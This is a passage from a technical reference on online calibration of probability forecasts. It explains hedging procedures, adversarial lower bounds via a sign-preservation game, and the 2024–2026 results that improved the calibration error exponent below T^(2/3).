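None of the errors is zero, and their sign changes between 25% and 50%, so the forecaster announces 25% with probability 0.10/0.35 = 2/7 and 50% with probability 0.25/0.35 = 5/7. The expected past error is then 2/7 × 0.25 − 5/7 × 0.10 = 0.

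Today's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Multiplying it by the past error of the announced value shows whether it reduces or adds to that past error. If the product is negative, the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, and if it is positive, the bin's surplus or shortfall grows.

| Forecast | Probability | Past error | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
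| 25% | 2/7 | +0.25 | 0.25 × 0.75 = +0.1875 | 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625 |
| 50% | 5/7 | −0.10 | −0.10 × 0.50 = −0.05 | −0.10 × (−0.50) = +0.05 |
| Expected product | | | 1/56 ≈ 0.018 | 1/56 ≈ 0.018 |

Rain makes the 25% bin worse and the 50% bin better, and dry weather does the opposite. Switching from dry weather to rain adds 1 to today's error for either forecast, which changes the expected product by the expected past error. That is zero, so the two expected products are equal. Even if the adversary knows the probabilities 2/7 and 5/7, it cannot gain by choosing one kind of weather over the other.

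An adversary who saw the draw could choose rain after a 25% forecast and dry weather after a 50% forecast. The expected product would then be 5/56, five times as large.

The expected forecast is about 43%, which is where a straight line between the errors at 25% and 50% would cross zero. The forecaster cannot announce 43% every time this happens, because that forecast would have its own bin and Oakes's adversary could exploit it.

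### The proof

The proof tracks the same score that Fudenberg and Levine used. Call it X, the sum over all bins of the number of days times the squared error. Let c be today's forecast and a the outcome. Suppose the bin for c already contains n days, with observed frequency f and error e. Adding today changes X by

2e(a − c) − e² + (f − a)²/(n + 1)

The first term is twice the product from the worked day. When the forecaster randomizes, the expected product is the expected size of the past error divided by 2N, whatever the weather. In the example, the expected size is 2/7 × 0.25 + 5/7 × 0.10 = 1/7, and dividing by 8 gives 1/56. The first two terms together therefore have the same expected value as |e|/N − e², and completing the square gives

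|e|/N − e² = 1/(4N²) − (|e| − 1/(2N))² ≤ 1/(4N²)

If both neighbours have errors larger than 1/N, this part is negative and tends to reduce the score. On a day when the forecaster announces a value with zero error, the first two terms are zero.

The third term is at most 1/(n + 1), because f and a both lie between 0 and 1. Over the whole record, a bin that ends up with k days contributes at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/k, which is no more than 1 + ln k. There are N + 1 bins, so after T days

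expected X ≤ T/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln T)

Since X/T is the calibration term of the Brier score, it is never smaller than the square of the average calibration error. This gives

expected average error ≤ √(1/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln T)/T)

As T grows, the logarithmic term shrinks to zero and the bound approaches 1/(2N). Foster and Hart also show that, with probability one, the error itself, not just its expected value, eventually stays below any level above 1/(2N).

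No rule restricted to this grid can guarantee less. As with Hart's grid, an adversary can exploit the rounding, here by making the chance of rain 1/(2N) every day, halfway between the two lowest forecasts. Alternating between those two forecasts doesn't help, because each has its own bin and the error is measured separately in each.

Foster and Hart also describe a version that balances surplus days instead of frequencies. In the worked record, the 25% bin has 2 rainy days too many and the 50% bin has 1 too few, so the forecaster would announce 25% with probability ⅓ and 50% with probability ⅔. This version is just as easy to run, but its error is larger, of order 1/√N, so balancing frequencies is worth the extra division.

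### How many days it takes

Foster and Hart state only the long-run result, but their proof contains an inequality that holds for any number of days. The version above has smaller constants because theirs also covers forecasts with more than two outcomes. With N = 10, so that the forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, the version above gives the following limits.

| Days | Limit on the expected average error |
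|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.9% |
| 10,000 | 11.7% |
| 100,000 | 6.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2% |

These are worst-case limits, and the procedure may do much better on a particular sequence. Still, its guarantee is weaker than the one from Hart's existence proof, which bounds the expected error at 10% after 1,000 days.

Multiplying by T turns the bound into a cumulative error of at most

T/(2N) + √((N + 1)T(1 + ln T))

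This is the same as the earlier √(mT) + T/m, apart from constants and the logarithm. If N is about (T/ln T)^(1/3), the cumulative error grows no faster than T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3). The extra factor of (ln T)^(1/3) is only about 2.4 for a million days, and it may come from the proof rather than the procedure.

For a fixed grid, the bound holds after every day, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the horizon. To bring the error to zero, Mannor and Stoltz restart their forecaster for periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 days and so on, each with a finer grid than the last. With probability one, the average error shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3), up to a factor of √(ln T).

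### Announcing both neighbours

The forecaster needs the random draw only because they must choose one of the two neighbours before seeing the weather. Gupta and Ramdas let the forecaster announce both as a range, such as "25% to 50%", and count the day in the bin of whichever end is closer to the outcome, which is the upper end if it rains and the lower end if it stays dry.

On the worked day, either outcome would improve the record. Rain would move the error at 50% from −0.10 to about −0.05, and dry weather would move the one at 25% from +0.25 to about +0.19. Gupta and Ramdas prove that a variant of Foster's rule keeps the average error within m/T of 1/(2m) without randomization, even if the adversary sees the range before acting. For a fixed grid, the excess over 1/(2m) therefore shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

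They argue that a narrow range is almost as useful to a listener as a single number. This is reasonable for a range of one or two points, but the test for a range is also more lenient, because the end that counts is chosen after the weather is known, and always in the forecaster's favour. The faster rate therefore doesn't apply to someone who must announce a single probability.

### Repairing the record

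Foster and Hart's procedure uses only the past errors, so it would give the same forecast for a shower, an election or a football match. On the worked day, the forecaster chose between 25% and 50% because a dry day would improve the record of one bin and a wet day would improve the other's. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure ensures that the past record can essentially only improve. Small expected setbacks, such as the 1/56, are still possible.

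A forecaster who is only repairing the record can appear to be learning. Suppose it rains every day, and the forecaster always announces the lowest value with zero error. With N = 4, they say 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% once each, and 100% from the fifth day on. The cumulative error is 1 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 2.5 days after the fourth day and stays there. The forecaster settles on the right answer because every lower value already has a nonzero error, without considering why it rains.

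Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration records may be common partly because hedging is easy. Their examples include FiveThirtyEight, the betting-odds site ElectionBettingOdds and the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. They extend the idea to markets. If calibrated price forecasts are easy to make, many traders may arrive at roughly the same forecast, and their trades will push the price towards it.

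They argue that calibration is so easy that we should not be surprised when people achieve it, but they do not claim that any of these forecasters consciously hedge. They propose checking whether forecasters' current errors tend to offset their past ones. They also note that people judge forecasters by accuracy measures such as the Brier score, on which a calibrated forecaster can still do poorly. How much calibration shows about a forecaster's knowledge is therefore a separate question.

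Hedging also explains some calibration records better than others, because the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast, as a daily weather forecaster does. ElectionBettingOdds based its record on 462 candidates' chances in 2016 and 2018, and many election results arrive on the same night. A forecaster can use one election's errors to adjust the forecasts for the next, but cannot correct for errors from race to race within a single night. Good calibration across those races would need another explanation, such as knowledge of the candidates.

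## Qiao and Valiant: how much error an adversary can force

Hart's argument shows that a forecaster can keep calibration error to at most on the order of T^(2/3). To find out how much of that error is unavoidable, we need an adversary who can force a large error on any forecaster.

The simplest adversary tosses a fair coin every day and makes it rain on heads. The forecaster does best by saying 50% every day, and over T days the number of wet days then differs from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average. That is 40 days after 10,000 and 400 days after a million. For two decades after Foster and Vohra's theorem, nobody could prove that any adversary can force an error of higher order than √T. Dean Foster brought the problem to the attention of Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant, two computer scientists at Stanford, who then found an adversary that forces an error of order T^0.528.

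### Why bad luck doesn't add up

An adversary can't force an error of order T^(2/3) just by using many different chances of rain, because the forecaster doesn't have to announce the true chance. A forecaster who always did so would have an error of that order, since they would need many bins and have bad luck in each, and as we saw, luck in k equal bins adds up to about √(kT) days. Qiao and Valiant give three examples of how announcing other chances defeats this strategy.

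One is merging, as in the earlier example with ten stretches of weather. If the adversary fixes the chances in advance, the forecaster can announce their average every day and keep the error to order √T.

The forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for 100 days, and the forecaster knows the next 100 days will be wet and the 100 after that dry. The forecaster says 50% on each of the first 100 days, and it rains on 44 of them, 6 fewer than the forecasts implied. On the first 12 wet days, they say 50% again, although rain is certain. Each of these days reduces the shortfall by half a day, so the 12 days remove it. The forecaster then says 100% for the rest of the wet stretch and 0% for the dry one, and finishes with no calibration error. If it had rained on 56 of the first 100 days, they would have said 50% on 12 of the dry days instead.

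Hedging can reduce the error even when the forecaster knows nothing about the coming weather. Suppose the 30% bin has 2 rainy days too few and the 70% bin has 2 too many. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts. If it rains, a 30% forecast reduces the cumulative error by 0.7 days and a 70% forecast increases it by 0.3. If it stays dry, a 30% forecast increases the error by 0.3 days and a 70% forecast reduces it by 0.7. Either way, the expected error falls by 0.2 days.

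### Early stopping

With merging, the error can be very large halfway through. In the ten-stretch example, the chance of rain rises from 10% to 100%, so it rains on only about 150 of the first 500 days, while the constant forecast of 55% implies 275. After day 500 the error is about 125 days, and the forecaster needs the wetter second half to cancel it.

The adversary can withhold the second half. In Qiao and Valiant's early stopping, the adversary abandons the original plan as soon as the cumulative error reaches some target B, and repeats one kind of weather until the end. At least half of the error then survives, for the following reasons:

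- The cumulative error is the total surplus plus the total shortfall, so at least one of the two is B/2 or more.
- If the surplus is at least B/2, the adversary makes it rain every day. A rainy day with forecast x adds 1 − x to the surplus in its bin, and 1 − x is never negative, so no surplus can shrink.
- Otherwise, the adversary keeps every day dry. A dry day with forecast x adds x to the shortfall in its bin, so no shortfall can shrink.

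The 100-day record at the start of this reference had a surplus of 5 rainy days in one bin and a shortfall of 2 in the other. If it rained every day from then on, no forecaster could bring the cumulative error below 5.

The adversary therefore only has to make the error large at some point before the horizon. This weakens the lower bound by at most a factor of two, which doesn't affect the exponent.

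### Sidestepping

To stop the forecaster from offsetting earlier errors with later ones, the adversary must control how the chance of rain changes. A forecaster with a surplus of rainy days in the 50% bin can reduce it only by forecasting 50% on days when the chance of rain is below 50%. If the chance stays above 50%, each new 50% forecast increases the surplus on average.

The adversary can therefore wait to see whether a run of days leaves a surplus or a shortfall, then move the chance of rain in the direction that keeps the forecaster from correcting the error. If a run at 50% leaves a surplus, the chance rises to 75%, and if it leaves a shortfall, the chance falls to 25%. After a run at 75%, the chance moves to 87.5% or 62.5% by the same rule, so it stays above every earlier value that left a surplus and below every one that left a shortfall. Qiao and Valiant call this strategy sidestepping.

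Each move halves the adversary's remaining range, so after 20 moves the range is narrower than one millionth. Over a million days, the forecaster could then announce a single number for the rest of the record, since an error of a millionth per day adds up to at most one day. Because the adversary gets only about log₂ T runs, this strategy forces an error of at most order √(T log T). For a million days, the extra factor of √(log₂ T) is about 4.5.

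To force error that grows as a higher power of T, the adversary must return to parts of the range it has already left, where the forecaster will correct some earlier errors. Qiao and Valiant turned the problem of preserving as many errors as possible into a board game.

### The sign-preservation game

The board is a row of empty cells. In each round one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or minus sign in it. The new sign removes every minus to its left and every plus to its right. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

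Each cell represents a chance of rain, increasing from left to right, and each round represents a run of days with one of those chances. The pointer represents the adversary. A plus means the run left a surplus of rainy days, and a minus means it left a shortfall. Removing a sign corresponds to repairing an error. The forecaster can repair a surplus during a later run with a lower chance of rain, and a shortfall during a later run with a higher chance.

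Here is a game on seven cells, which stand for chances of 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and so on up to 87.5%.

| Round | Cell | Chance of rain | New sign | Removed | Signs on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | + | none | + in 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 75% | − | none | + in 4, − in 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 62.5% | + | none | + in 4 and 5, − in 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 87.5% | − | − in 6 | + in 4 and 5, − in 7 |
| 5 (with reuse) | 6 | 75% | + | none | + in 4, 5 and 6, − in 7 |

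The first three rounds follow the sidestepping strategy, and all three signs remain. There is then no empty cell between 5 and 6, so the pointer must lose at least one sign. It picks cell 7 and loses the minus in cell 6. Picking cell 1, 2 or 3 would have lost both pluses. The minus is lost because the forecaster can say 75% on days with an 87.5% chance of rain. Each such forecast reduces the shortfall in the 75% bin by an eighth of a day on average, so about 80 of them eliminate a shortfall of 10 days.

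In Qiao and Valiant's game, the pointer can use each cell only once, so it cannot get more than three signs from here. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues introduced a version in which the pointer may pick an emptied cell again and the labeler chooses which of the removable signs to remove (*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, 2024). In the example, reuse allows a fifth round and a fourth surviving sign. Reuse also matches the forecasting problem more closely, because an adversary can return to a 75% chance of rain after the forecaster has repaired that bin.

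The rules also account for hedging. If the labeler removes every sign it can, all the remaining pluses lie to the left of all the remaining minuses. The forecaster could repair the opposite pattern, a shortfall in a low bin and a surplus in a high one, by tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70%.

### Boards within boards

The pointer can save t signs on 2^t − 1 cells by halving the range each time, but that is only three signs on 7 cells and eight on 255. Qiao and Valiant save more signs by nesting one board inside another.

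Suppose there are 65,025 cells, arranged in 255 blocks of 255. The pointer plays eight rounds inside one block and saves all eight signs, at least four of which must be the same. If most are pluses, the pointer treats the whole block as a single cell containing a plus and afterwards plays only in blocks to its right. If most are minuses, it plays only in blocks to the left. This keeps the majority signs safe, though the others may be lost.

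The pointer visits eight blocks in this way, choosing them by the same halving strategy. After 64 rounds, the last block still has all eight of its signs and each of the other seven has at least four, so at least 36 signs remain. Simple halving on the same board would save only 15.

Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of cells by 255, the number of rounds by 8 and the number of surviving signs by at least 4.5. So on a board with n cells, about n^0.271 signs survive about n^0.375 rounds.

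### From signs to calibration error

Suppose the pointer has a strategy that always saves at least S signs using n cells and R rounds. The adversary chooses n evenly spaced chances of rain between one third and two thirds, and each round lasts at most T/R days. At the end of a round, the adversary checks whether the bins around the current chance have more surplus or more shortfall, puts the corresponding sign on the board, and looks up the pointer's next move.

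If most of the forecasts in a round are close to the true probability, random variation creates a gap of about √(T/R) days in the nearby bins. The forecaster cannot close much of this gap while the sign survives. With S surviving signs, the total error is about S√(T/R), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The forecaster may instead spend at least half of a round announcing numbers further from the true chance. Each of these forecasts is off by about 1/n or more, so together they contribute about T/(Rn) days of error. To show that these errors don't just cancel earlier ones, we can add up the surpluses in all bins below the true chance and the shortfalls in all bins above it, counting gaps in the opposite direction as negative. Each distant forecast raises this total on average. If the total rises by M during the round, it must have been at most −M/2 at the start or at least M/2 at the end. The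 cumulative error is at least the absolute value of this total, so it was at least M/2 at the start or the end, and the adversary can use early stopping.

The adversary can therefore force an error of about the smaller of S√(T/R) and T/(Rn). A larger board lets more signs survive, but it also puts the chances of rain closer together, so a forecast far from the true chance adds less error. The two quantities are equal when T = Rn²S², and both are then nS². For the nested boards, T is about n^2.918 and the error is about n^1.543. Dividing the exponents gives an error of about T^0.5287, which Qiao and Valiant state as T^0.528 to leave room for a logarithmic factor.

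The improvement over the coin-tossing bound matters only for extremely long horizons. Even without constants, T^0.5287 is about 1.5 times √T when T is a million days. With the constants in the proof, the new bound exceeds the coin-tossing bound only when T has more than 200 digits. The result's importance is theoretical, because it ruled out √T as the minimax rate.

### A better conversion

Dagan and colleagues improved both the conversion and the pointer's strategy. In Qiao and Valiant's conversion, a single round of distant forecasts has to produce the adversary's whole target error. Dagan and colleagues instead count such a round as one more sign.

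Suppose the chance of rain is 60% and the forecaster keeps saying 40%, so the 40% bin builds up a surplus of rainy days. The adversary then puts a plus in the cell for 60%. While that plus remains, every later chance of rain is above 60%, so the forecaster can't remove the surplus at 40%.

A round of distant forecasts now needs to produce only as much error as one surviving sign. The balance becomes √(T/R) = T/(Rn), which gives T = Rn². Each surviving sign is then worth about n days of error, and S signs are worth nS. If n^b signs survive n^a rounds, then T is n^(a+2) and the error is n^(b+1). Up to logarithmic factors, the adversary can therefore force an error of

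T^((b+1)/(a+2))

The table shows the exponent of T that each conversion gives for two strategies. The second is the new one from Dagan and colleagues.

| Pointer's strategy | Rounds | Surviving signs | Qiao and Valiant's conversion | Dagan and colleagues' conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested boards | n^0.375 | n^0.271 | 0.529 | 0.535 |
| Coin tosses | n^0.421 | n^0.317 | 0.535 | 0.544 |

### An adversary who never looks

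In the new strategy, the pointer tosses coins to choose all the cells before the labeler places any signs. The smallest example has four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses one coin to choose between cells 2 and 3 for the first round, and another to choose between cells 1 and 4 for the second. The labeler's first sign survives with probability ½, whichever sign it is, because the second cell is equally likely to be on either side of it.

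The general strategy depends on two whole numbers, d and k, with k no larger than d. The small example has d = 2 and k = 1. If C is the number of ways to choose k things from d, the pointer plays C rounds on a board of C × 2^(d−k) cells. A sign is safe if k particular coins all land the right way, so it survives with probability at least 2^(−k). Increasing k makes each sign less likely to survive but can allow many more rounds. The best compromise for calibration is k equal to about 15% of d, which gives the exponents in the table.

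Since the pointer doesn't need to see the signs, the adversary doesn't need to see the forecasts. Before the first day, the adversary draws the whole sequence of cells and divides the T days into batches, one for each cell in the sequence. Each batch has its own chance of rain, between 25% and 75%, and the adversary never stops early. Dagan and colleagues proved that this oblivious adversary forces an expected error of order T^0.54389 on every forecaster. This was the first proof that an oblivious adversary can force an error that grows faster than √T.

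Merging fails here because the forecaster doesn't know where the chance of rain will go next. Suppose the forecaster says 50% every day, and today's chance is 60%. With probability at least 2^(−k), the chance of rain will never drop below 60% again, and the surplus in the 50% bin will keep growing on average. The same holds for any other forecast and for errors in either direction. In the proof, Dagan and colleagues weight each bin's error by the probability that the chance of rain has crossed that bin's forecast for the last time. With some corrections, the sum of these weighted errors grows on average every day, whatever the forecaster does.

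The result also means that a forecaster can do badly without a real opponent. The bound applies to the average error over the sequences the adversary might draw, so every forecasting rule has at least one fixed sequence of wet and dry days on which its expected error is that large.

Qiao and Valiant's adversary was adaptive, since it used the forecasts both to choose the next chance of rain and to decide when to stop. They conjectured that randomization could replace both uses, and the oblivious adversary supports that conjecture. But neither paper shows whether an adaptive adversary can force a higher power of T than an oblivious one.

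### How far the game could go

In November 2026, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) still listed T^0.54389 as the strongest lower bound for the standard calibration error. A month earlier, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* proved the best current guarantee for the forecaster, which has an exponent of about 0.663. The minimax rate therefore lies between these two bounds.

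*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an adversary can force an error of T^(2/3) under a stricter test, in which the forecaster must be calibrated separately on each of three groups of days. A day's group may depend on the forecast as well as on other information. The bound matches the best known guarantee for that problem up to logarithmic factors.

For ordinary calibration, the sign-preservation game would give the same exponent if the pointer could save a fixed fraction of n signs over n rounds. With a and b both equal to 1, the formula would give T^(2/3), while Qiao and Valiant's conversion would give only T^(3/5). But the pointer can't save that many signs, even with reuse. Dagan and colleagues proved that the labeler has a strategy that leaves at most about n^(1−ε) signs for some fixed ε > 0.

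## Below T^(2/3): the improved guarantees of 2024 to 2026

The labeler's strategy limits what an adversary can gain from the sign-preservation game, and a forecaster can copy it to beat T^(2/3). In June 2024, Dagan and colleagues used it to prove that a forecaster can keep the expected cumulative error to order T^(2/3 − ε/18), where ε is the constant from their bound of n^(1−ε) surviving signs. This was the first improvement on Foster and Vohra's T^(2/3) bound. They presented the result in June 2025 at STOC, an annual symposium on theoretical computer science.

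### Making errors on purpose

As in Hart's proof, the forecaster starts out knowing each day's true chance of rain, and the error in each bin splits into luck and bias, which here means the difference between the true chances and the forecast.

With K different forecast values over T days, chance adds an error of order √(KT) at most, so using fewer values reduces this error but increases the bias. Hart's forecaster always rounds to the nearest grid value and doesn't try to undo the resulting bias, while Dagan and colleagues' forecaster deliberately creates bias in a direction that may be easy to undo later.

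Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on each of 1,000 days. A forecaster who says 45% every day will see about 50 more rainy days than predicted, and one who says 55% will see about 50 fewer. Random variation typically shifts the total by only about 13 days, so the forecaster can choose the sign of the error.

As in the game, the forecaster can later repair a surplus at 45% only if the chance of rain falls below 45%, and a shortfall at 55% only if it rises above 55%. The forecaster must pick a direction before knowing where the chance will go next, just as the labeler must pick a sign before knowing the pointer's next cell.

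### Many games at once

This simple version can fail if the adversary returns to a 50% chance of rain while the surplus at 45% remains. In the game, the pointer can't pick a cell that already has a sign, so the labeler's strategy doesn't cover this move. If the forecaster keeps saying 45%, the surplus grows without adding any signs to the board, so a limit on the number of signs no longer limits the error.

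Dagan and colleagues' forecaster therefore plays many games at once. Each cell in a game represents an interval of probabilities, and each game caps the bias that one cell may store. The caps are 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on, up to a maximum H. When a cell reaches its cap, the forecaster moves to the matching cell in the game with the next cap. When the cell is full at every cap, the forecaster moves to games whose cells are half as wide. Forecasting for a million days requires nearly 200 games.

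Each day, the forecaster follows two steps:

1. **Removal.** If some cell stores more than one day of bias that today's chance of rain would allow the forecaster to reduce, announce that cell's forecast.
2. **Placement.** Otherwise, go through the cells that contain today's chance, from the widest to the narrowest, and stop at the first one below its cap. If it has no sign, get one from the labeler. For a plus, announce a value below the cell's interval, and for a minus, one above it.

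For example, one game might have cells for 0–12.5%, 25–37.5%, 50–62.5% and 75–87.5%, while a twin game covers the intervals in between. Suppose today's chance is 30%, and the labeler puts a plus in the second cell. The forecaster announces 12.5%, which adds 0.175 of a day to the expected surplus. If the surplus has grown to 3 days and the chance then falls to 5%, the forecaster announces 12.5% again, and each such day reduces the surplus by 0.075. This always works because the gaps between the cells keep every chance in a lower cell of the same game below 12.5%.

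The removal step connects the signs to the error. The forecaster places a new sign only when no cell has more than a day of removable bias, so any signs it erases belong to cells that are already nearly clear of bias. The total bias in a game is therefore at most about the game's cap times the number of surviving signs, plus a day or two for every cell used.

### Why the exponent falls

The caps also limit the luck, because they limit how many different forecasts the adversary can make the forecaster use. In a game with n cells, each day adds at most 1/n of a day to a cell's bias, so it takes at least nH days to fill a cell to the maximum cap. Only then does the forecaster use the narrower cells inside it. The number of forecasts at each width is therefore at most about n, and also at most about T/(nH). The smaller of these two numbers is never more than √(T/H), and adding up all the widths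 changes only the constant. With K = √(T/H), the luck is of order

√(KT) = T^(3/4) / H^(1/4)

A similar argument limits the bias. To put a sign in the same cell twice, the adversary must refill the matching cell in the game with the next smaller cap, which takes many days. A game with n cells and cap H therefore has at most about T/(nH) useful rounds. Even if the labeler plays badly, at most about √(T/H) signs can survive. Each holds up to H days of bias, so the total bias is at most about √(HT).

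With H = T^(1/3), the luck and the bias are both T^(2/3), which is the old guarantee. For a million days, H is 100, the forecaster uses about 100 different forecasts, and the luck and the bias are each about 10,000 days, ignoring constants.

A good labeler reduces the bias to about H(T/H)^γ, where γ = (1−ε)/(2−ε) is slightly less than ½. The forecaster can then use a slightly higher cap, which means fewer forecasts and less luck. Bias and luck then both fall below T^(2/3), and balancing them gives an exponent of (4−ε)/(6−ε), which is just under 2/3 − ε/18.

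The argument so far assumes that the forecaster knows the true chances. The minimax theorem removes this assumption, as in Hart's proof, but again it proves only that a suitable forecaster exists, without constructing one.

### How the labeler saves a little at every level

It remains to show that the labeler can keep the number of surviving signs below n^(1−ε). Suppose the labeler wants to leave at most a constant times n^α × t^β signs after t rounds on n cells. When t = n, this improves on the trivial limit of n only if α + β < 1.

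The labeler splits the board in half, splits each half again, and continues down to single cells. If the two halves get t/2 rounds each and don't affect each other, their limits add up to

2 × (n/2)^α × (t/2)^β = 2^(1−α−β) × n^α × t^β

With α + β = 0.98, the leading factor is about 1.014, so the halves together exceed the target by 1.4%. The labeler can meet the target by saving 1.4% at every split. A board with about a million cells has 20 levels of splits, over which the saving compounds to about 24%. Each doubling of the board adds a level, so a fixed percentage saving per level lowers the exponent. Any fixed saving, however small, is enough if α + β is close enough to 1.

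The halves affect each other, because a move in the right half removes every minus from the left half, and a move in the left half removes every plus from the right half. How this helps depends on how the pointer divides the rounds.

If the pointer plays at least twice as often in one half as in the other, the labeler doesn't need the removals. Since β is less than 1, the sum of the two limits is largest when the halves get equal numbers of rounds. With β = ½, 50 rounds in each half give √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, while an 80–20 split gives about 13.4.

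If both halves have had many rounds and the pointer then switches from one to the other and back, the left half keeps only pluses and the right half only minuses, which removes a large number of signs.

The hard case is a pointer who plays in the left half for a long time, then moves to the right half and stays until they have played about as many rounds there as on the left. Suppose 40 pluses and 40 minuses remain on the left before the move. The move removes the 40 minuses, but the pluses remain as long as the pointer stays on the right. If the right half also ends up with 40 of each, the board has 80 pluses and 40 minuses.

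This imbalance helps the pointer, because the board is usually half of a larger one. If the pointer next plays to the right of the whole board, all the board's minuses disappear, and if the pointer plays to the left, all the pluses do. The pointer can keep whichever sign is more common, so the labeler needs to limit the larger count.

The labeler does this by favouring minuses in the right half. In Dagan and colleagues' proof, one step of favouring divides the limit for one sign by 1.5 and multiplies the limit for the other by 1.5. If the 40 pluses on the right become 27 and the 40 minuses become 60, the whole board has 67 pluses and 60 minuses. That is 127 signs instead of 120, but the pointer can take only 67 of them to the next part of the game instead of 80.

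The labeler carries out this preference by passing a number down through smaller and smaller boards to a single cell, where the number determines the sign. The labeler can't know when the pointer will switch halves for the last time, so it guesses how long play will continue and starts again with a larger guess whenever the last one was too small. The guesses grow quickly enough that signs left over from earlier attempts don't cancel the saving.

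Dagan and colleagues showed that some α and β with a sum below 1 satisfy all these cases, but they didn't calculate α and β, so they gave no value for ε or for the calibration error exponent.

### Zhang's algorithm

Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^{2/3-ε}) Error Bound* (July 2026) replaced the minimax step with an algorithm. The paper relies on the fact that Dagan and colleagues' procedure controls the bias equally well for any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, even if they aren't the true chances of rain.

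Zhang's forecaster therefore draws a stand-in for the true chance at random from a grid with spacing 1/√T, and the procedure turns this stand-in into a forecast. The error in each bin is then the sum of two differences. The procedure controls the difference between the stand-ins and the forecast, and an added correction layer controls the difference between the outcomes and the stand-ins by choosing the probabilities for the draw.

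For each forecast value, the layer keeps a running total of outcome minus stand-in over the days with that forecast. Each evening, it works out which forecast each possible stand-in would lead to and looks up that forecast's total. It then chooses probabilities that balance these totals, much as Foster and Hart's forecaster balances past errors.

Suppose a stand-in of 30% would lead to a forecast with a total of +4, and one of 31% to a forecast with a total of −6. The layer can draw 30% with probability 0.6 and 31% with probability 0.4, so that the expected total is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. Multiplying each total by today's outcome minus the stand-in gives an expected product of

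- 0.6 × 4 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 6 × 0.69 = 0.024 if it rains
- −0.6 × 4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 6 × 0.31 = 0.024 if it stays dry

As in Foster and Hart's procedure, the expected product is small and the same in either weather.

As a result, the sum of the squared totals grows only in proportion to T. With K forecast values, the absolute values of the totals then add up to at most about √(KT), the same limit that held for errors due to luck when the forecaster knew the true chances. Zhang thus gets the same exponent as Dagan and colleagues, with an extra factor of log T in the error.

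The running time is of order T^(7/2) × log T. On each of T days, the algorithm tries about √T stand-ins, and for each one it copies the history of all the games, which can take about T² steps. Ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, that is about 3 × 10^10 steps for a thousand days and 10^21 for a million. Zhang aimed only to show that the running time is polynomial, and used plain copying instead of more efficient ways to store the games.

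### The first explicit exponent

In October 2026, Eric Dai and Maxwell Fishelson, one of Dagan's co-authors, quantified the improvement for the first time. Their paper, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, proves that a forecaster can keep the expected error to order $T^{0.662942288}$.

Part of the gain comes from a simpler labeler, which has two phases on each board instead of the four in Dagan and colleagues' labeler. In phase one, separate labelers handle the two halves of the board until both halves have had enough rounds. In phase two, a single labeler handles the whole board and favours one sign. After a set number of rounds, about 41% of the number of rounds in the busier half, the labeler returns to phase one.

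With only two phases, the conditions for the proof are simple enough for a computer to search for good parameters. Dai and Fishelson found values that limit the surviving signs to a constant times

n^0.00825 × t^0.95746

The two exponents add up to about 0.96571, so ε is about 0.03429. Their search found other parameters that would lower the final exponent by only 0.000000006. A much better result will therefore need a new strategy or a sharper analysis.

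They also improved the step from the game to calibration. Their forecaster uses several caps only for the widest cells and a single cap for each narrower width, which reduces the number of games from order (log T)² to order log T. If the widest cells divide the range from 0 to 1 into about N intervals, the two main parts of the error are, ignoring constants,

- bias: T / N^(1+ε)
- luck: √(TN)

With ε = 0, these are the same as the rounding error and luck in Hart's proof. The labeler's contribution is the extra ε in the exponent of N. The two parts are equal when N = T^(1/(3+2ε)), and both are then

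T^((2+ε)/(3+2ε))

For ε = 0.0342855641, the exponent is 2.0342855641/3.0685711282, or just under 0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues' formula, 2/3 − ε/18, gives 0.66476 for the same labeler, so the new conversion nearly doubles the reduction below 2/3.

Dai and Fishelson still use the minimax theorem to remove the need to know the true chances, so their proof doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. Zhang points out that a better labeler would directly improve the efficient algorithm too.

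### How large the improvement is

For a million days, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^0.66294 is about 9,500, so the average error falls from 1% to 0.95%. Halving the average error takes about 7.8 times as many days instead of 8. The new expression is half the old one only when T reaches about 10^81.

These comparisons ignore constants, which make Hart's bound the stronger guarantee for any practical horizon. The constant in Dai and Fishelson's limit on surviving signs is about 2 × 10^20. With n rounds on n cells, their limit is lower than the trivial limit of n signs only if n exceeds 10^593. The labeler may do far better than the proof guarantees.

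The improvement shows that T^(2/3) is not the minimax rate for ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration is therefore easier than the three-group test in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, where an adversary can force an error of order T^(2/3).

### The remaining gap

The exponent of the minimax rate is still known only to lie between 0.54389 and 0.66294.

| Result | Exponent an adversary can force | Exponent a forecaster can guarantee | Gap |
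|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 0.5 | 0.66667 | 0.167 |
| Qiao and Valiant, 2020 | 0.528 | 0.66667 | 0.139 |
| Dagan and colleagues, 2024 | 0.54389 | below 0.66667, by an unstated amount | below 0.123 |
| Dai and Fishelson, 2026 | 0.54389 | 0.66294 | 0.119 |

For a million days, again ignoring constants, the adversary can force an error of about 1,800 days, and the forecaster can guarantee about 9,500.

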